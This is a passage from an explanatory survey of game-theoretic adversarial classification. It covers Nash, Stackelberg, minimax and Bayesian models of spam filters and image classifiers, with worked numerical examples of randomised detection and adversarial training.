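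This is better evidence than the simulation, since real spammers wrote the mail. But mail also changes over the years for reasons unrelated to filters, and the test doesn't separate these changes from the spammers' reactions. The advantage shrank as the training set grew, so it may be small for a large provider, which has plenty of training mail. The Nash filters also took up to 150 times as long to train.

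The sender's payoffs were not really known either. Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate ρ_S, the sender's penalty for altering mail, from the newest mail available before the test period. Changing ρ_S barely affected performance on that mail, but clearly affected performance on later mail. They concluded that ρ_S is hard to estimate without labelled future mail or some other knowledge of the senders, and fixed it at 8 for one filter and 2 for the other. Although the theory assumes complete information, these filters used a guessed value and still beat filters that ignored the sender.

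The model allows honest senders to rewrite their mail, which few of them do in reality, but this turned out to be a minor concern. In the equilibrium for the provider's mail, the sender added 0.7 words and deleted 1.0 per legitimate message, compared with 22.5 added and 31.2 deleted per spam message.

### When the attacker sees the filter first

*Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) describes three cases in which a learner would be unwise to play the Nash equilibrium. In the first, the game has several equilibria and the two sides may play different ones. In the second, the attacker can probe the filter before writing the spam. In the third, the attacker doesn't play the equilibrium, and both sides may do arbitrarily badly.

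They propose that the learner commit first and allow for the reaction:

choose w to minimise the learner's cost at X′, where X′ minimises the sender's cost given w.

X′ stands for all the altered messages. The problem is bilevel, with one optimisation nested inside another. If several reactions are equally good for the sender, the learner prepares for the one that is worst for the learner. *Adversarial Machine Learning* notes that the model assumes full information on both sides, meaning the sender knows the filter and the learner knows the sender's costs and possible moves.

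Bilevel problems are NP-hard even when everything in them is linear. Brückner and Scheffer simplify theirs by solving the inner problem by hand. If the sender can move a message freely in the space of features and pays for the squared distance, the cheapest way to lower its score is to move it directly against the filter's weights:

x′_i = x_i + τ_i w.

The learner then has to predict one number, τ_i, for each message instead of a whole new message. The size of τ_i increases with the sender's gain from a lower score and decreases with ρ_S. Standard software can solve the resulting problem, but it may stop at a local optimum. Researchers are still working on this difficulty, and *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (2026) addresses the special case in which the learner's prediction loss is squared error.

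Hardt and colleagues obtained a much stronger guarantee for a particular family of costs. They call a cost function separable if it has the form

c(x, x′) = max(0, c₂(x′) − c₁(x)),

so that the destination and the starting point enter separately. The threshold example fits, with both functions equal to the score. Acceptance is worth 2, so a person at x can get in if some accepted x′ has c₂(x′) below c₁(x) + 2. Only the accepted point with the lowest c₂ matters. However intricate a rule is, it lets in the same people as a plain threshold on c₂, and the learner has just one number to estimate from labelled cases.

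Hardt and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible error for such costs, even when the pattern would be hard to learn in the ordinary way. They also prove that getting close to the optimum is NP-hard for general cost functions. The argument about the lowest-cost accepted point requires everyone to move, as in Version A. In Version B, good cases stay where they are, so a rule can treat them differently than a threshold would.

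Solving for the attacker's best response can also produce an attack that is useless in practice. *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a spammer who wants to send "Your account has been compromised! Click here to recover it". Rewording it as "Your account is in danger! Click here to fix it." gets it past a simple filter. A string of random letters evades the filter even better, so if the model rewards only evasion, the spammer's best response is gibberish and the learner trains against spam that nobody would send.

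Their remedy lets the attacker control only a few of the training messages, between 1 and 10 in the experiments, and requires each altered message to stay similar to its original. They measure similarity by the angle between a language model's numerical representations of the two texts, on a scale where 1 means identical. The reworded spam scores 0.992 and the gibberish 0.735, so a minimum of 0.9 allows the first and rules out the second.

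Benfield and colleagues trained filters on the 2,000 earliest items from a collection of 68,338 emails and from a much larger collection of Amazon reviews, some of them fake, and tested them on later years. The restricted model beat ordinary logistic regression in every year and the filter of Brückner and Scheffer in most years. Its improvement over a model with an unrestricted attacker was smaller, but its results varied much less across 100 random starting points. The charts somewhat overstate its advantage over logistic regression, because they show its best settings for each test year, which a provider could not know in advance.

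The loosest similarity limit, 0.9, gave the worst typical results. Letting the attacker control 10 messages gave the best results in 2001 and 2006 and the worst in 2002 and 2003. The learner is supposed to know how far a real attacker will go, but here too the researchers had to search for this by trial and error. Benfield and colleagues suggest measuring it from pairs of original and disguised messages, but concede that a provider is unlikely to have the originals.

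Liu and Chawla (2009), in *A Game Theoretical Model for Adversarial Learning*, and Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton (2011), in *Classifier Evaluation and Attribute Selection against Active Adversaries*, reversed the order of play. They let the attacker move first and looked for the point at which the arms race would stop. Brückner and Scheffer object to this order because an attacker who moves first reveals what the future data will look like, which leaves the learner with an ordinary fitting problem.

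### Why the learner should randomise

All these learners end up with one fixed filter, usually of a shape that the researchers chose beforehand. Dritsoula and colleagues instead allow every possible classifier and every random mixture of classifiers. The price is a simpler account of the payoffs. A case comes from an attacker with probability p and otherwise from a normal user, whose behaviour follows a known distribution P_N. The attacker picks a pattern of behaviour v and receives

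R(v) − c_d if the learner flags it, and R(v) if not.

R(v) is the reward from the attack and c_d the cost of detection. The learner's payoff per case is

−p × (attacker's payoff) − (1 − p) × c_fa × (share of normal users flagged),

where c_fa is the cost of a false alarm. (Dritsoula and colleagues divide this by p, which changes nobody's choices.) Both players choose at the same time and know all these numbers.

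The attacker keeps the reward even after detection. This assumption fits malware in an app store, which has already earned money from advertisements or stolen data by the time the store removes it. The detection cost is then the attacker's lost future income, and the learner gains the same amount. The assumption does not fit an email filter, as Dritsoula and colleagues acknowledge, because spam that nobody sees earns nothing.

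In an example with two attacks, L gives the attacker a payoff of 1 and H gives a payoff of 3. The attacker loses 4 if detected, and the defender loses 5 for a false alarm. Attackers make up 20 per cent of cases. Normal users behave like H 10 per cent of the time and like L otherwise.

No fixed rule is stable. If the learner never flags H, every attacker plays H. Always flagging H is then worthwhile, because the learner gains 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 per case from detections and loses 0.8 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 to false alarms. But if the learner always flags H, attackers switch to L, and the learner still loses 0.4 per case to false alarms without catching anyone. Flagging L would lose too much, 3.6 per case in false alarms, because most normal users behave like L.

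The learner does better by flagging H at random. If it flags H with probability q, the attacker gets 3 − 4q from H and 1 from L. These are equal when q = ½. The attacker in turn must play H just often enough that the learner has no preference between flagging and not flagging. If a share h of attackers play H, flagging gains 0.2 × h × 4 and costs 0.4, so h = ½. Attackers then receive 1 on average, and the learner's payoff is

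−0.2 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = −0.4.

The learner's payoff is −0.6 under either of the best fixed rules. If it never flags, it loses 0.2 × 3 to attackers who play H. If it always flags H, it loses 0.2 to attackers who play L and 0.4 to false alarms. Randomising cuts the loss by a third.

The random choice also protects the learner in a way that the Nash filters of Brückner and colleagues do not. When the learner flags H half the time, both attacks give the attacker a payoff of 1, so the learner gets −0.4 whichever attack it faces. Dritsoula and colleagues prove more generally that no attacker in their game, strategic or not, can push the learner below its equilibrium payoff. They add that a learner facing a predictable attacker might prefer to exploit the pattern.

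### Thresholds and imitation

A classifier chooses which patterns of behaviour to flag, so the number of possible classifiers doubles with each added pattern. Ten patterns allow 2^10 = 1,024. Dritsoula and colleagues prove that the learner can get its equilibrium payoff using only threshold rules, which flag every pattern worth at least some amount t to the attacker. Ten patterns with different rewards require only 11 such rules, including the one that flags nothing.

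The proof begins by observing that a mixture of classifiers affects payoffs only through the probability that it detects each pattern. All patterns that the attacker uses in equilibrium must have the same expected payoff, or the attacker would drop the worse ones, so patterns with higher rewards must carry a higher risk of detection. Flagging a pattern that the attacker never uses would only cause false alarms, so the learner doesn't flag it. The detection probability therefore never falls as the reward rises, apart from some technicalities about patterns that normal users never show. A randomly drawn threshold can produce any such set of probabilities, because the chance of flagging a pattern is the chance that the threshold falls at or below its reward.

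The same reasoning determines the probabilities. Over the range where the attacker is indifferent, the probability of detection must rise from one pattern to the next by the difference in reward divided by c_d. In the example, this is (3 − 1) / 4 = ½. In a larger example from the paper, an attacker can hit a server up to 100 times, each hit is worth 1 and c_d is 120, so the learner assigns probability 1/120 to each threshold inside the range it uses.

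Dritsoula and colleagues use this result to criticize standard classifiers. Logistic regression, for example, draws a straight boundary through the features, whatever the attacker wants. They argue that the boundary should follow the attacker's reward, and that a classifier whose boundary has the wrong shape will fall short however well it is trained.

The attacker's side of the equilibrium follows from the learner's indifference. Flagging pattern v gains p × α(v) × c_d, where α(v) is how often attackers use it, and costs (1 − p) × c_fa × P_N(v). If attackers used the pattern more often than the point where these are equal, the learner would always flag it. If they used it less, the learner would never flag it, and they could safely use it more. So

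α(v) = [(1 − p) / p] × [c_fa / c_d] × P_N(v)

for every pattern that the learner flags some of the time but not always. Attackers hide among normal users in proportion to how many of them there are. If 2 per cent of normal users show one such pattern and 1 per cent another, attackers use the first twice as often.

Attackers, however, imitate only the most rewarding patterns, because they gain nothing by copying harmless behaviour that brings little reward. In the two-attack example, the formula gives α(H) = 4 × 1.25 × 0.1 = 0.5, so attackers choose H and L equally often, while normal users behave like L nine times as often as like H. Although 10 in every 18 cases that look like H are attacks, flagging these cases only breaks even, because the defender loses more from a false alarm than it gains from a detection.

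Dritsoula and colleagues also use the model to decide whether new data is worth buying. In one experiment, the learner could observe a second feature of each user's behaviour. The learner's equilibrium payoff rose, but much less than it would have if the attacker had not adapted, so an engineer who tested the new feature on old attacks would overestimate its value.

These results assume that the attacker's penalty for being detected is the same for every attack, which would not hold for tax fraud, where the fine depends on the amount. They also require a single type of attacker. The method fails with two or more types because the game no longer reduces to one table of payoffs.

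### What a wrong payoff costs

Like the network owner's monitoring rate, the learner's flagging rate in the two-attack example depends only on the attacker's payoffs, provided H is worth flagging. A learner who misjudges how much H is worth to the attacker will therefore flag at the wrong rate.

| Learner believes H pays | Flags H | Attacker's best response | Learner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% of the time | always H | −0.5 |
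| 3 (correct) | 50% of the time | either | −0.4 |
| 4 | 75% of the time | always L | −0.5 |

In the first row, H is worth 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 2 to attackers, so they prefer it to L. The learner loses 0.2 × 2 to attacks and 0.25 × 0.4 to false alarms, for a total of 0.5. In the last row, H is worth 3 − 0.75 × 4 = 0, so attackers choose L. The learner then loses 0.2 to attacks and 0.3 to false alarms.

Each unit of error in the learner's estimate of the attacker's payoff from H makes the learner 0.1 worse off. The estimate would have to be off by 2, putting the payoff at 1 or 5, before the learner did as badly as with the best fixed rule. Knowing the payoff exactly therefore helps, but less than randomising does. In this game, a random threshold based on a rough estimate of the attacker's payoffs beats a fixed threshold.

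The error doesn't lower the learner's payoff unless the attacker exploits it. If attackers keep playing H half the time, the learner gets −0.4 at any flagging rate, because that mix makes it indifferent between flagging and not flagging. Complete information helps the learner only to the extent that the attacker can find out the flagging rate and respond.

These mild and symmetrical penalties also depend on the assumption that an attack harms the learner exactly as much as it benefits the attacker. Dritsoula and colleagues point out that if the harm and the benefit differ, the equilibrium strategies stay the same, because the learner's choice of rule doesn't affect the difference, but the learner's payoff changes. Suppose H still earns the attacker 3 but does harm worth 10. Both players still mix half and half, and the learner's payoff is −1.1. If the learner underestimates the attacker's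 reward and flags only 25 per cent of the time, attackers always play H and the learner gets −1.9. If it overestimates the reward and flags 75 per cent of the time, attackers always play L and the learner gets −0.5, which is better than its payoff at the Nash equilibrium.

A learner who could commit publicly to flagging H slightly more than half the time would do better still, with a payoff of almost −0.4, because every attacker would then choose L. When attacks do far more harm than they earn the attacker, as Rao and Reiley found for spam, overestimating the flagging rate needed to deter them is much safer than underestimating it, provided that attackers notice how often the learner flags them.

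## Assuming the worst instead of knowing the payoffs

A learner that bases its flagging rate on the attacker's payoffs does worse if it gets those payoffs wrong. The minimax approach doesn't use them and instead treats the game as zero-sum. The learner decides which changes an attacker could make, assumes the attacker will always make the most damaging one, and chooses the classifier that does best under that assumption.

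Most research of this kind concerns images. Neural networks, the usual classifiers for photographs, can recognise an object reliably but fail when someone changes the pixels by amounts too small to notice. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. It is hard to say what anyone would gain by making a network mistake a frog for a truck, or what they would spend to do it, so researchers usually describe the attacker only by a limit on how much the image can be changed.

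### The objective and its approximate solution

The learner chooses the classifier f that minimises

the average over (x, y) of [ max loss(f(x′), y) over all x′ in B(x) ].

Here x is the original input, y is its true class and B(x) is the set of inputs that the attacker can turn it into. The inner maximum is the attacker's move and the outer minimum is the learner's. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the expression is the robust error, which is the share of cases that the classifier gets wrong after the attacker has moved. The earlier models subtracted a penalty for each change, whereas this one lets the attacker choose any input in B(x) without penalty, but none outside it.

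The standard test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Colour values run from 0 to 255, and the attacker can usually change each one by up to 8.

Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a large network, so adversarial training, as *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes it, approximates the solution in two alternating steps. The first step searches for the worst x′. It calculates how the loss changes with each pixel, moves the image slightly in the direction that raises the loss, moves it back into B(x) if it has left, and repeats. The second step adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss on the altered images.

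The justification is Danskin's theorem. If the loss is smooth and the first step finds the true maximum, then adjusting the weights to reduce the loss at that maximum also reduces the worst-case loss. Neither condition holds for real networks, so the 2017 paper relies on experiments in which the worst-case loss fell consistently during training.

An attack that misses the worst x′ makes a classifier look safer than it is, so researchers compare networks using a common set of strong attacks. The usual set is AutoAttack, which combines four methods, and the public leaderboard RobustBench records the results (*VanillaBench*, 2026). The best CIFAR-10 model, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), classifies 73.71 per cent of images correctly under attack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks it first. None of the 98 CIFAR-10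 models that *VanillaBench* took from the leaderboard was published after 2024.

Accuracy is much higher on unaltered images than under attack. An older copy of the leaderboard, in *Initial Query* on the security researcher Nicholas Carlini's website, lists a 2023 model first, with 93.27 per cent accuracy on unaltered images and 71.07 per cent under attack. An attacker could therefore make that model fail on more than a fifth of the images it would otherwise get right.

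Adversarial training still greatly improves accuracy under attack. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020), an ordinary network classified 88 per cent of unaltered images correctly, but none under attack. An adversarially trained network classified 83 per cent of unaltered images correctly, and 42 per cent under attack.

### Why the order of moves matters

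In the min-max problem, the learner commits to a classifier and the attacker sees it. Reversing the order gives a max-min problem, in which the attacker commits to a way of altering the data and the learner then fits the best classifier to the result. Whoever moves second has more information, so the learner's error in the max-min problem is never higher than in the min-max problem. If the two errors differ, the game has no Nash equilibrium.

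Suppose an email provider can run only one of two filters on each message. A spammer can get past filter A by misspelling the key words, or past filter B by putting the text in a picture, but can't do both without making the message unreadable.

| | Provider runs A | Provider runs B |
|---|---|---|
| Spammer misspells words | delivered | blocked |
| Spammer uses a picture | blocked | delivered |

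If the provider commits to a filter first, the spammer picks the matching disguise and all the spam gets through. If the spammer commits first, the provider picks the other filter and blocks everything. The share of spam that gets through therefore has a min-max value of 100 per cent and a max-min value of zero.

Suppose the provider now tosses a fair coin for each message. Either disguise then works half the time, which halves the spammer's success, even if the spammer knows the odds, as long as they can't see how the coin lands. A spammer who moves first can protect themselves in the same way, by using each disguise half the time. The spammer then succeeds 50 per cent of the time whichever side moves first, and the two mixtures form a Nash equilibrium of this game, which is known as matching pennies.

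Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, prove that randomisation closes the gap between the min-max and max-min values for any bounded loss with a mild continuity property, provided the learner can choose any probability distribution over its classifiers. The players can then get as close to a Nash equilibrium as they like. The attacker needs to randomise only when moving first, because against a known mixture of classifiers some definite change to each input is always a best response.

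The theorem does not show that randomising beats a well-chosen fixed rule. In the example that Meunier and colleagues use to motivate it, half the cases are negative and have the value 0, while the positive cases are split between −1 and 1. The attacker can move any case by 1. Each of two classifiers has a robust error of 100 per cent, and an even mixture of them has 75 per cent. The mixture has the lowest error only because the comparison leaves out the rule that labels every case negative. That rule is wrong only about the positive cases, so its robust error is 50 per cent.

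### When a mixture beats every fixed rule

Pinot and colleagues study two-class problems and give the attacker a small penalty for making changes. Without the penalty, the attacker loses nothing by moving every case towards the boundary between the classes, even cases that can't cross it. This can produce a trivial equilibrium in which the data shift but the best boundary stays the same.

With the penalty, the attacker moves only cases close enough to the boundary to cross it. Suppose all the positive cases near the boundary cross to the negative side. The strip they left contains only negative cases, so the learner would rather classify it as negative. That moves the boundary, and the old attack is no longer the best one. Pinot and colleagues prove that no pair of deterministic strategies is stable in this game. They also prove that, for any deterministic classifier, some mixture does better.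 The mixture uses that classifier with high probability and otherwise uses the best response to the attack on it.

Their experiments followed this method, using an adversarially trained network 80 per cent of the time and a second network, trained on attacks against the first, the other 20 per cent. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack rose from 42 to 55 per cent, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 83 to 80 per cent. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, accuracy under attack rose from 26 to 40 per cent.

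These gains are probably overstated. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, report that later work found such mixtures more vulnerable than the original papers had claimed. Meunier and colleagues trained their mixtures jointly and reported a much smaller gain, just over one percentage point on CIFAR-10. Training took about four times as long for two networks and twelve times as long for four.

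Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, work out exactly when a mixture helps:

robust error of the mixture = average robust error of its members − average matching-penny gap.

For each case, the gap is the total probability of the classifiers in the mixture that the attacker could fool using a separate change for each, minus the largest total probability of classifiers that a single change can fool. In the email example, the spammer can fool either filter, but no single change fools both, so the gap is 1 − ½ = ½. The filters' average error is 1, and subtracting the gap gives the mixture an error of ½.

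A mixture of classifiers can improve on a single one only if its members have different weaknesses. Classifiers that apply different thresholds to the same score don't, because a change that gets past a strict threshold also gets past a lenient one. The members must also be nearly as good as the best available classifier, or their higher average error will cancel the benefit. In one example from the paper, half the cases belong to one class and have identical features, and the rest are split equally among three other points. No linear classifier achieves a robust error below 1/3, but an even mixture of the two best achieves 1/4.

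A second theorem limits this advantage by showing that, with two classes, for every mixture there is a deterministic rule that is at least as robust. For two equally likely filters, the provider could block a message if either filter flags it, or only if both do. The average robust error of these two rules equals that of the mixture, so at least one of them is as robust as the mixture. In the email example, blocking when either filter flags a message stops all the spam, and blocking only when both do stops none of it. The mixture stops half, and is useful only because the provider can't run both filters on the same message.

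*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* gives an example in which averaging the scores of two linear classifiers produces a rule that is easier to attack than either. A mixture, by contrast, is never easier to attack than its weakest member.

The second theorem appears to conflict with the results of Pinot and colleagues and the random thresholds of Dritsoula and colleagues because, unlike their work, it assumes an attacker who cares only about causing errors within a hard limit.

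In Version B of the threshold example, only bad cases can raise their scores, and the best fixed rule has an error of 20 per cent. Suppose the learner instead rejects everyone below 4, accepts everyone above 6, and between those scores accepts with a probability that rises steadily from 0 to 1. Raising a score by one point then improves the chance of acceptance by at most one half. Since acceptance is worth 2, the extra point is worth at most 1, which is what it costs, so nobody gains by raising their score. The rule accepts a quarter of the bad cases between 4 and 5 and rejects a quarter of the good ones between 5 and 6, for a total error of 5 per cent.

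But if bad cases can raise their scores by up to 2 points without losing anything, they will make any change that improves their chances. The random rule's error then rises to 22.5 per cent, while a fixed threshold of 5 still has an error of 20 per cent. Randomising helps in this example only because attackers weigh what they lose by each change against what they gain.

Randomising can help even against an attacker who faces no penalty for changing inputs, if there are more than two classes. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five equally common cases arranged in a ring, each of a different class. The attacker can make any two neighbours look identical. If a fixed rule always gets one case right, the attacker can make it misclassify either neighbour, so the rule can protect at most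 two of the five cases and its robust error is at least 3/5. When two neighbours look identical, a random rule can choose either class with equal probability, which reduces the error to 1/2. The paper constructs other examples in which the difference between the fixed and random rules' errors is close to 1/2. A spam filter could not benefit in this way if it only separates spam from legitimate mail, because it has just two classes.

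### Why best responses may go round in circles

Even when an equilibrium in fixed strategies exists, the players may not reach it by responding to each other. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, treat adversarial training as this process. In each round, the attacker finds the changes to the data that most hurt the current classifier, and the learner fits the best classifier to the altered data. They study a linear classifier and assume the features are independent within each class.

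Suppose a feature averages 0.2 in positive cases and −0.2 in negative ones, and the attacker can change it by 0.5. A learner trained on clean data gives the feature a positive weight. The attacker lowers it by 0.5 in positive cases and raises it by 0.5 in negative ones, so the averages become −0.3 and 0.3. The retrained learner gives the feature a negative weight. The attacker then raises the original values by 0.5 in positive cases and lowers them by 0.5 in negative ones, so the averages become 0.7 and −0.7, and the learner returns to a positive weight.

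Balcan and colleagues call a feature non-robust if the attacker's limit is at least as large as the absolute value of the feature's average. They prove that a nonzero weight on such a feature never keeps the same sign from one round to the next. If the data contain enough of these features and the learner's penalty on large weights is high enough, the classifier never converges.

An equilibrium exists, and all equilibria have the same classifier, which ignores non-robust features. In the example, the attacker can make the feature average zero in both classes by moving it only 0.2. The feature is then useless to the learner, which gives it zero weight, so the attacker has no reason to do anything else. This doesn't contradict the result of Pinot and colleagues, because the attacker here isn't penalized for useless changes.

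This cycle resembles the one caused by Dalvi and colleagues' spammer, who kept switching between two sets of good words. The learner can avoid it by predicting the attack instead of reacting to the last one. For a linear classifier, a simple formula gives the worst change an attacker can make, and Balcan and colleagues show that a learner who includes that change in the objective and minimises it gets the robust classifier. Their proof that the cycle occurs assumes a learner who refits completely after each attack. Large networks usually take only a small step before the attack changes, so the theorem suggests that their training may not converge but doesn't prove it. In Balcan and colleagues' experiments, standard adversarial training also failed to converge.

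Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, find a different fault in the standard method. The learner wants to minimise the number of errors, but this number changes in jumps, which gives the training algorithm no direction to follow. In practice, the learner therefore minimises a smooth substitute and the attacker maximises it. Robey and colleagues prove that this substitution removes all guarantees about the robustness of the trained classifier.

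The usual substitute for classification error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives the true class. An attacker who maximizes this loss may choose a change that causes no error over one that does. Suppose that there are three classes and that one change leads to probabilities of 0.40 for the true class and 0.30 for each of the others. A second change leads to 0.45 for the true class, 0.50 for one wrong class and 0.05 for the other. The attacker prefers the first because its loss is higher, 0.92 against 0.80, but only the second makes the network give the wrong answer.

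Robey and colleagues therefore give the players different objectives. Their method was about as robust as standard adversarial training, but it avoided the known problem of robustness on new images declining as training continues. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the argument that the objectives must differ if the learner is to keep its guarantees. The attacker still wants to cause as many errors as possible, and only the functions that the two players optimise have changed. The 2023 paper doesn't claim that real attackers have aims of their own, though its title may suggest it.

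### Is the worst case the right case?

Brückner and colleagues object that zero-sum models are often too pessimistic, and their objection applies to all these methods. In Version A of the threshold example, where everyone wants acceptance, a learner who knows the budget can set the threshold at 7 and make no errors. The standard minimax learner assumes that every case will move in whichever direction causes a mistake, so it expects bad cases to raise their scores and good ones to lower theirs. It predicts an error of 40 per cent at every threshold from 3 to 7, so it has no reason to prefer 7.

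Assuming the worst can also lower the defender's payoff when attacks are rare. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier* (2021) analyses a game in which attacking and defending both have costs. Under some conditions, its only equilibrium is mixed, so the attacker attacks only part of the time and the defender alternates between classifiers. In the CIFAR-10 results of Pinot and colleagues, adversarial training lowers accuracy by 5 percentage points on unaltered images and raises it by 42 on attacked ones. If accuracy is all that matters, adversarial training is worthwhile when attackers alter more than about 11 per cent of images. A spam filter could easily face attacks at that rate, but many other systems are hardly ever attacked. Pinot and colleagues call it highly unrealistic that an attacker could alter every image a self-driving car's camera might receive.

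One argument for the minimax approach is that its guarantee doesn't depend on the attacker's payoffs, so it holds even if the learner misjudges them. In Version B, the random rule makes 5 per cent errors when each point of change has a cost to the attacker and 22.5 per cent when changes are free, whereas the fixed threshold makes 20 per cent in both cases. But the random rule risks only 2.5 percentage points of extra error for a possible reduction of 15, so a learner comparing average errors would prefer it unless it thought free changes at least 86 per cent likely. The minimax rule makes more sense when a single failure would be disastrous, or when the learner has no basis for putting a probability on the attacker's costs.

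The guarantee also depends on B(x), the set of allowed changes, which is an assumption about the attacker. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that researchers who claim to study security under a given set of rules should name at least one realistic situation that fits those rules. A rough attempt would be enough, though the paper calls it the "bare minimum". The usual limit on pixel changes is hard to justify this way. A spammer who sends pictures can start with a new picture and has no reason to stay within 8 steps of an old one.

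The usual limit does not match human perception either. Turning a photograph by a few degrees changes many pixels by far more than 8 steps, yet people still recognise what it shows. But *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* found that people also misclassified many of the altered images that its best network got wrong. Some changes within the limit evidently alter what a picture appears to show, so we should not expect any classifier to score 100 per cent on this test.

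A learner who chooses B(x) may also be guessing the payoffs without saying so. In the threshold example, the attackers' reach of 2 points is their manipulation budget, which depends on their payoffs. If acceptance is really worth 4, they will move up to 4 points, and the error of the fixed threshold doubles to 40 per cent. Assuming the worst is a more convincing substitute for knowing the payoffs when the limit comes from something other than what attackers are willing to spend, such as how much a spammer can change a message before nobody can read it. A learner who doesn't know the limit may be able to learn it through repeated play. One who knows roughly what changes cost can keep the minimax form but take the worst case over a range of possible cost functions.

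## Modelling uncertainty about the attacker's payoffs

Most defenders know something about the attacker's payoffs without knowing them exactly. A bank can tell roughly what a stolen card is worth, and a university knows that applicants pay for test coaching, though not how much each of them would spend. A defender can describe this uncertainty in two ways. It can assign each possible attacker a probability, called a prior, and choose the classifier with the lowest average loss. Or it can list the plausible attackers without assigning them probabilities, which gives an uncertainty set, and choose the classifier whose worst loss over the set is lowest.

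### What a misjudged budget costs

In Version A of the threshold example, everyone can raise their score, and a learner who believes the budget is 2 sets the threshold at 7. If the budget is 2, the learner makes no mistakes. If it is 1, only people with true scores above 6 can reach 7, so the learner rejects the good cases between 5 and 6, and its error is 10 per cent. If it is 3, everyone above 4 can reach 7, so the learner accepts the bad cases between 4 and 5, and its error is again 10 per cent. In general, a threshold t has an error of |t − 5 − b| / 10 when the true budget is b.

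| Rule | Budget 1 | Budget 2 | Budget 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 6 | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| Threshold 7 | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Threshold 8 | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Random between 3.5 and 6.5 | 7.5% | 7.5% | 7.5% |

If the learner knows only that the budget lies between 1 and 3, no fixed threshold guarantees an error below 10 per cent. The error exceeds 10 per cent if the threshold is below 7 and the budget is 3, or if the threshold is above 7 and the budget is 1.

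The random rule in the last row has a better guarantee. Like the random rule for Version B, it raises the chance of acceptance too slowly for anyone to gain by moving. The chance rises from 0 at a score of 3.5 to 1 at 6.5, which deters everyone whose budget is 3 or less, so the error is the same for every budget in the range.

A learner with a prior would often choose differently. Its best fixed threshold is always 5 plus the median of the prior. If all budgets from 1 to 3 are equally likely, that threshold is 7, with an average error of 5 per cent, compared with 7.5 per cent for the random rule. If the prior gives a budget of 1 a probability of 80 per cent and a budget of 3 the remaining 20 per cent, the best threshold is 6, with an average error of 4 per cent. But if the true probabilities are the reverse, the average error at 6 is 16 per cent.

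A prior can also describe a mixed population instead of the learner's ignorance. If half of all people have a budget of 1 and half a budget of 3, a threshold of 6 produces an error of 10 per cent every time. If everyone has the same budget and the learner thinks 1 and 3 are equally likely, the average error is also 10 per cent, but the actual error is either 0 or 20 per cent. Someone who will deploy the classifier only once may care a great deal about this difference.

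### Games with a prior over the attacker

A game is Bayesian if a player has only a prior over another player's payoffs. Each possible set of payoffs is called a type. The attacker knows their own type, while the learner knows only how likely each type is. In a Bayesian equilibrium, the learner's strategy gives it the best average result over all types, and every type of attacker best-responds to that strategy.

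Brückner and colleagues had needed a value for the sender's penalty for altering mail and ended up fixing it by hand. Großhans, Sawade and colleagues (2013), in *Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems*, a team that included Brückner and Scheffer, let the learner put a prior on such parameters instead. Their learner predicts a number rather than a class, and its goals conflict with the attacker's without being exactly opposite. In outline, the players minimise

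learner: the average over types θ of [ prediction loss on the data that type θ has altered ] + penalty for large weights

attacker of type θ: loss from the learner's predictions + cost of the alterations, both as type θ values them.

Großhans and colleagues derive conditions under which exactly one Bayesian equilibrium exists. In experiments, they compare the equilibrium strategy with the Nash strategy, minimax and ordinary linear regression. Each alternative corresponds to a special belief about the attacker. A learner plays Nash if it is certain of the attacker's type, minimax if it is certain that the attacker's aims are the reverse of its own, and uses ordinary regression if it is certain that nobody will alter the data.

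For some years, theorists could prove the existence and uniqueness of an equilibrium only for quadratic costs. The equilibrium was also hard to compute, which limited applications, because a continuous prior covers infinitely many types and the equilibrium has to specify an alteration for each one. Later work extended existence and uniqueness to a class of smooth, convex costs, and found two special cases that reduce to problems of ordinary size, with simple algorithms for solving them.

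### Which attackers to deter

Dritsoula and colleagues had allowed the learner to use any classifier, but their method needed a single type of attacker and the same penalty for every detected attack. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* removes both restrictions. An attack v earns a type-i attacker U_i(v) if it passes and costs them D_i(v) if the learner flags it. The attacker's gain is the learner's loss. If the learner flags v with probability π(v), a type-i attacker who uses it expects

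U_i(v) − π(v) × [ U_i(v) + D_i(v) ].

Suppose the learner decides to let type i earn at most G_i. The lowest probability of detection that achieves this for every type is

π(v) = the largest value over i of [ U_i(v) − G_i ] / [ U_i(v) + D_i(v) ], or 0 if that is negative.

The learner now has to choose only one number G_i for each type, however many possible attacks there are. Lower values reduce losses to attacks but increase false alarms. To apply the result, the learner draws a random number between 0 and 1 and flags every case whose π(v) is at least that large.

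The two-attack example shows how the prior over the attacker's payoffs enters the model. Attackers make up 20 per cent of cases and lose 4 if detected. The learner loses 5 for each false alarm, and normal users behave like attack H 10 per cent of the time. Attack L is worth 1 to an attacker. Attack H was worth 3 before, but suppose it is now worth 4 to 70 per cent of attackers and 2 to the rest.

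| Flags H | Attackers who get 4 from H | Attackers who get 2 from H | Learner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of the time | play H | either | −0.58 |
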